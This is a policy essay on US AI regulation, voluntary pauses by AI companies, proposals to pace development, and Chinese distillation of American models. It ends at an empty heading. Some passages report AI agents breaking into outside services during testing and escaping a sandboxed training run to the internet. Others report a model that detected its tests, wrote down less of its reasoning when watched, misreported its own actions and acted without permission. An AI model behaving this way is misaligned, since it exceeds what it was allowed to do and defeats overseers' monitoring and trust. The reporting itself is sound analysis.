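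New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups SB 315 with the other two as closely related safety laws. It describes the state duties at issue as transparency, outside audits and incident reports. None of these duties gives a state the power to halt development. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would license private bodies to certify models. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer with a certificate would gain some protection in court if its model later caused harm.

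California and New York came close to banning the release of dangerous models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm and required them to be able to shut down models they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025 but dropped it in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Both states ended up with laws that mostly require disclosure. A state may learn from a disclosure that it ought to act, but it would still need another law giving it the power to do so.

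### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed much stronger powers in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys these proposals. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What would justify it | What would stop |
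|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | Operation of the system |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Release or use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the law itself | No separate finding | Advanced development, until a new safety agency exists |

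The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce act against a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it posed an imminent risk of contributing to a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and involves a weapon, an unsupervised attack or crime by the model, or the model's escape from human control.

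The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. Together, the two orders could last at most 135 days without a new finding. Every order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

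Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had none of these features. The bill would also make such orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official acting for a different reason, such as espionage, might still try to use export law.

This bill gives more attention to published weights than the AI Act does. Making a model available for others to copy counts as deployment, so the Secretary could forbid an American developer to publish weights it had not yet released. An order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, including by distillation. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not apply to a stranger in another country who has downloaded the weights.

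The FRONTIER Act also addresses an excuse that the dropped Diffusion Rule allowed, that a stronger open-weight model is already available. The Act ignores risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but it doesn't count other AI models of this kind as "elsewhere". An American developer therefore could not escape an order simply by showing that a Chinese model gives the same answers. The developer might still try, because another clause refers more loosely to help with weapons that is "not publicly available".

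The bill could apply to a foreign developer that does business with Americans. But the Chinese model in the example above would not be covered, since 2 × 10^25 is a fifth of the threshold. If the model were larger, Commerce would have the same trouble collecting a fine as the European Commission.

The AI Kill Switch Act fits open weights poorly. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, which a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A model given away for free would probably not earn enough to qualify. The bill also might not cover the incident that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model library,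 during an internal test of an unreleased model. It covers incidents that occur outside testing and involve systems that companies offer to others.

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop development before a model proves dangerous. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Current models can already do the first two to some extent, so it would matter a great deal how many of these criteria a model must meet.

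None of these proposals was law in December 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by late September. In November the Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Her version would let stricter state laws stand and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. She has published an outline but not the bill's text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

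### The administration's position

President Trump has called the people who want a slowdown "negative forces" and prefers what he calls "self-policing". On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, who agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves room for regulation later, but both it and the White House programme for vetting models before release are voluntary. A company can leave either without breaking the law, and neither applies to a Chinese developer.

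The administration has also resisted state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill, written by a Republican, mainly covered safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

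This is hard to reconcile with the June order. The most likely explanation is that the administration objects more to standing rules than to intervention itself. That leaves developers with few legal duties, but the government can still act against one of them without warning.

The new Congress can't easily override a Trump veto. That takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans have backed restrictions, but a law that can halt a model before 2029 will probably need Trump's signature.

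### The case for licensing and the case against

The emergency powers above all let a developer proceed until the government objects, whereas a licensing requirement would bar it from training or releasing a model until an agency approves. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, comes closest to a licensing requirement. It would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and bar developers from deploying them without taking part in the testing.

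The best reason to require a licence for open weights is that a government can't recall them once they are published. It has to know about the danger beforehand, and it is more likely to know if the developer must first prove the model is safe. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do. If regulators often can't tell whether a model is dangerous, a rule that requires them to prove danger before blocking it will let many dangerous models through.

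Opponents expect the largest companies to capture such a system. Tests and lawyers cost a new developer nearly as much as an established one, and agencies tend to hire from and listen to the companies they regulate. The FRONTIER Act limits the burden on smaller developers by requiring continuous outside assessment only of those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would then face less scrutiny. Companies can still influence their overseers when they pay their own assessors, as Anthropic's draft would allow if the fee does not depend on the result. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, welcomes the act's annual government reports on whether auditors stay independent, citing them as a lesson from finance.

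A licence also gives officials wide discretion, even though nobody agrees on what counts as safe. Assessors under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted way to calculate either, so an official who disliked a company could always find a reason to refuse it a licence. Trust in officials is already low, as the suspicion that the June order was a grudge shows. Written findings and appeals help, but under a licence an understaffed agency can stop a model by failing to answer.

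The remaining objection is that AI work will go elsewhere. Europe offers some evidence of this, but more for products than for research. In 2024 and 2025 the American company Meta released Llama models that could interpret images, but their licences excluded companies based in the EU. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. It kept training the models while withholding them from those companies. A developer can skip a market only if it can do without the customers there, and an American company would find it much harder to do without customers in the United States.

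The scope of the licence determines how much of its lead the United States would lose. A two-month review before public release costs developers sales but need not slow their research. But if each generation takes six months to develop, and every training run must first wait two months for approval with no useful work done meanwhile, American developers would advance at three quarters of their old speed. A seven-month lead would then last 28 months if their Chinese rivals did not slow down.

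## The company pauses of 2026 and the proposed waiting period

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter to all AI developers. Its signers asked them to pause training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. According to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, about 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer agreed to the pause, no government imposed one, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

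In 2026 two developers held back some of their work, although neither was bound by a firm promise to do so. Anthropic had pledged to pause training if it could no longer control its models, but it withdrew the pledge in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Each company chose what to pause and could restart whenever it liked.

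### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, it had a second reason for caution when it found that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

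OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still paused on 1 September, when the company published *Path to Astra* (2026). Other small-scale training and testing continued. Meta was speeding up at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

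OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its research computers from the internet and to extend its monitoring of what models do during training. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That extra demand continued after the pause, so it may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did.

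OpenAI released Astra in early September. In one of the company's tests, models given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She also says the safety testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause had made the company's computers more secure, which is easier than finding out whether a model is safe.

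The wider pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access got through a flaw in the network settings and questioned a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under rules OpenAI had described in August, staff who could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes were supposed to pause the activity. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had fixed the problem. OpenAI set no date, and it is unclear when training restarted. By 22 November it was publishing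 measurements of GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model, though it may have done much of the work on them before the suspension.

OpenAI separately held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model wrote better than its predecessors and handled long tasks with less help. But it misreported its own actions more often, started work without asking permission, and turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had been trying to make it less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

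Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a product but did little to slow development. The September training pause did not cover the model, and OpenAI planned to train its base further and build more GPT-6 models from it, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more models would follow soon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent reached the chatbot.

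### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced this in his second essay, on 30 November. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. If the company isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

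Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work over the preceding months, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The transfers may slow the company more than the delay does, because they take people away from capability research for as long as they last.

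Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse, but it still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to customers on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them leads an independent ranking of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's progress has also sped up. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety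 concerns* reports. At that speed, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before.

### Proposals to slow every developer

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, which is a smaller request than the pause that campaigners sought in 2023. Fist and Khan would also prepare now and slow down only if automated research passed a danger threshold set in advance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist,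 Khan and colleagues say they are still unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

The idea spread quickly among executives in September. Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Musk in supporting it, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 14 September, Altman said he too wanted developers to slow down rather than stop, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

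Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access and check whether its safety practices match its claims. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's commitment to admit such evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes both commitments but says neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

Amodei's second essay would turn such commitments into law for companies at or near the frontier. It sets out five principles:

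- Companies assess risks at each stage from training to release, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test and audit the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- Developers wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
- Regulators can block a model that reaches a set level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

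### How the waiting period would work

Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March under a 60-day rule. Its researchers could study the model at once, but they could not use it to make future models more capable until the end of April. They could keep using older models for that work. The rule would not by itself stop the developer from selling the new model, since it restricts only one use. Amodei wants to keep people involved in each round of improvement and give them time to understand a model before they use it to build the next one.

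Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It applies to each newly trained model that advances the frontier and exempts research on alignment, safety and security. Its length is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants Congress to require.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modelled how much time these measures would gain. In its forecasts, AI first automates AI research completely and later automates nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. If a developer kept to a 14-day wait throughout, the first would be delayed by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining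 would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

A six-week postponement has so little effect because the research behind the model continues. Staff keep testing ideas with smaller models and with help from older ones, and in January they can apply what they have learned to the postponed run. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made their research 5% faster, the loss is about 42 × 0.05, or roughly two days of work. This calculation is much simpler than the group's own, but it gives a similar answer.

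A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Each model starts helping with research late, so its successor is finished late and then has to wait too. The loss also grows as models take over more of the research, which is probably why the modelled delay is longer for the second milestone.

These estimates are medians of wide distributions. Lifland says the 60 to 90 day estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic continues its experiment until the milestones arrive, which it has not promised to do. Lifland thinks the pretraining estimate is slightly too low.

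All the results also depend on how much models speed up research. If new models help researchers less than the group expects, a waiting period will delay progress less, but there will also be less danger of the runaway improvement it is meant to prevent.

### Thresholds based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November. Developers would agree not to exceed a set level of capability until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. After reaching a specified safety milestone, they could move to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of looking for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

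Developers would need a common measure of capability, and Pachocki suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. A model that always narrows the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains.

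OpenAI measured its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). These scores are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 and 2.5 equally likely tokens, respectively. Despite this small difference, GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to get answers to open problems in mathematics that it had been posing for over a year. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also thinks AI could help produce many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up.

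Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is a forecast, not the limit he wants developers to adopt. A limit would be hard to set because nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given score. Developers also use different test data, so their figures are not directly comparable. They could share a test set, as Microsoft AI has already done by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data as OpenAI.

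Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that time, OpenAI improved its models mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all of this progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and wants developers to combine perplexity with other measurements.

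### Limits on research compute

Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that a developer may use for AI research, while letting it use the rest of its chips to serve customers. He argues that this suits present conditions better than pacing by safety cases, under which a developer must show with evidence that a model is safe before going further. Amodei's fifth principle and Pachocki's thresholds both roughly follow the safety-case approach.

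A safety-case rule lets a developer go at full speed until a model reaches a threshold. Someone must then decide whether the evidence is good enough, and Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so weak. For example, testers cannot rely on Astra's good behaviour because the model often detects that it is being tested. A cap on computing power avoids that judgement because a regulator only has to measure how much is used, and it also slows research between thresholds.

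But a cap also slows harmless research, and it does not keep a dangerous model off the market once the developer has built it. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus says that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from better use of the same compute, not from more compute. A cap could therefore become less effective over time, and regulators would have to keep lowering it to get the same slowdown. ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gave up a large share of its compute would fall behind less than one might expect. A government could reasonably require both a cap and a safety case, since a cap limits the speed of research and a safety case limits what a developer may do with the result. Despite his doubts about safety cases, Lifland supports giving the government power to block models because he trusts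 companies even less to weigh the risks.

### Whether the companies' pauses are real

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer who uses Anthropic's products, therefore calls this a pause that nobody can see. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and has not said that anyone checks.

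Some evidence suggests that the delay happened. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could expose the company to legal action, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Embedded evaluators could check the 14 days if they could see which projects used the new model and when, but the public would still have to rely on what the company let them publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

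Tech Trenches also suggests a commercial motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, and the share price rose 15.9% that day. The blog lists earlier warnings that AI companies issued around the time of product launches or fundraising. It also repeats the objection that new rules favour rich companies. Anthropic had been showing Congress a draft bill that would have overridden some state rules, whereas the essay says that states should be free to go further than federal law.

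The share price is weak evidence, because funds that track a major stock index had to buy Anthropic's shares that same day. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it relative to competitors. Amodei says the company gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. A company can benefit from looking cautious and still lose revenue or time by being cautious, so its motive for a measure is a poor guide to whether the measure works.

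### Pacing or an immediate pause

Lifland and his colleagues want AI research to pause as soon as possible. They would use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and they think stopping first would show Beijing that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The group's preferred deal, Plan A, includes a joint pause of a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

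Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how long safety research will take. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks researchers will need many years to learn how to ensure that an AI far more capable than people behaves as intended, which is much longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, the United States cannot gain enough time on its own, however it slows down.

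The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks and keep its business running, but they do not settle whether a long pause is feasible. In August, OpenAI was waiting for its engineers to secure a set of computers, and it could tell when they had done enough. Developers who paused until they understood how to control a much more capable AI would have no clear way to tell when they had finished, and they would face pressure from investors and rivals throughout.

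Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would recognise this in time. One problem with Lifland's plan is that Chinese developers could catch up during the talks. Beijing might gain by prolonging the talks, so Washington would need to decide beforehand how long it would wait.

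## What Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed

The race argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. That depends on how much of their progress comes from American models. Several researchers tried to estimate that share in 2026, but their figures are rough, partly because there is no agreement on how far behind Chinese models are now.

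### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every leading model on this index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

These figures are imprecise. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, which OpenAI's o3 had passed in mid-April, seven and a half months earlier. But given the margin of error, DeepSeek's score could be anywhere from about 141 to 147. At 147 it would have been about five months behind, and at 141 at least ten.

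Most published figures, including these, measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time a Chinese developer will need to reach today's American level. A government planning a pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips, researchers and help from AI.

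Open-weight models seem to be closer behind. MIT researcher Shayne Longpre, citing Epoch AI's work, puts them three to six months behind the best closed models, according to Fast Company Middle East. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks, NDTV reports. These figures can differ from the Chinese average because some open-weight models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are available only as hosted services.

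Other measures make the gap look small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, as The Next Web (2026) reported, based on ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In March the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little in itself, because it would change if the scale started at a different number. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% on a set of leading benchmarks in June, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Neither the Stanford nor the Bloomberg figure converts easily into how many months Chinese models are behind.

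All these measurements start when a developer releases a model, although American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch AI's seven-month lag. The adjustment can be larger for a single model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, predicted in June that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. A Chinese model that matched it in December would be six months behind counting from Mythos's release, but ten months behind counting from when Anthropic first had it.

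### Ways to follow a leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a racing cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. They can train on a leading developer's outputs, steal its secrets, copy methods it has already proved, and buy the same specialised data and practice tasks far more cheaply once sellers offer them more widely.

Just knowing that something is possible helps a follower. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several other developers produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives this example and an older one, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

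Copying a method still takes time. If a training run lasts three months, the leader gains three months while the follower trains. American developers can also read Chinese papers and study Chinese open-weight models. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

Distillation probably helps followers most, because it transfers ability directly from one model (the teacher) to another (the student). Outputs that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the results.

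DeepSeek tried distillation with its own R1 model as the teacher. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI concludes from this and similar evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction was far larger on a set of mathematics problems than on the science questions, so a student can look better on a single test than it is in general.

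The researcher Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, mostly gives it a start. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. A follower has to run that training on its own chips. On this view, distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, but they still need compute.

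### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it named three Chinese developers, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude (Particle News gives the split between them). In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September Anthropic's list had grown to seven developers, and most of the counts were much higher (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

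| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
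| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the two totals cover different periods.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The developers mostly reached it through resellers, which open thousands of accounts under false identities. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot also passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept some for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

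The developers also used Claude for work other than distillation. Alibaba used it to help build training infrastructure and research the design of new models, and Z.AI used it to grade the outputs of Z.AI's models. Chinese developers would also lose this help if the best American models became unavailable to them, and an estimate that covers only distillation leaves it out.

These numbers come from a company that competes with the developers it accuses and wants Washington to act against them. American security agencies support the general charge. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies that they said had mined American models since 2024. But the number of exchanges does not show how much the student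 models learned from them.

Chinese critics see politics in the campaign against distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique in the industry. That is true of distillation in general, but Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that all three leading American companies considered the Chinese distillation campaigns a breach of their terms of service. Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, objected that Anthropic's February report accused three companies, not the whole country. This objection has weakened since September because Anthropic's list now includes most of the best-known Chinese developers.

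### How far the countermeasures work

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and run classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic traces suspicious accounts to the company behind them where it can, and may ask users for proof of identity. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests such measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says testers posing as attackers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

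Even a 90% cut in the tokens collected from a model might leave enough to distil it. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, more than twice the amount needed to distil R1. A 99% cut would have left 1 billion, which might be too few. The comparison is loose, because a newer model with broader abilities may take more data to copy.

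Companies also can't hide everything a model does. When Claude writes software on a customer's computer, the customer sees which files it changes and which tests it runs. Another developer can train a model on those actions without the reasoning behind them and check the resulting code automatically. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most in this kind of programming, where they are also closest to the American frontier. This copying is worrying because a model that programs well on its own can help build its successor.

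When one company adds a safeguard, distillers can switch to another company's models. Anthropic says that Z.AI gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking ability and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because Z.AI judged their safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its new measures.

### What following is worth in months

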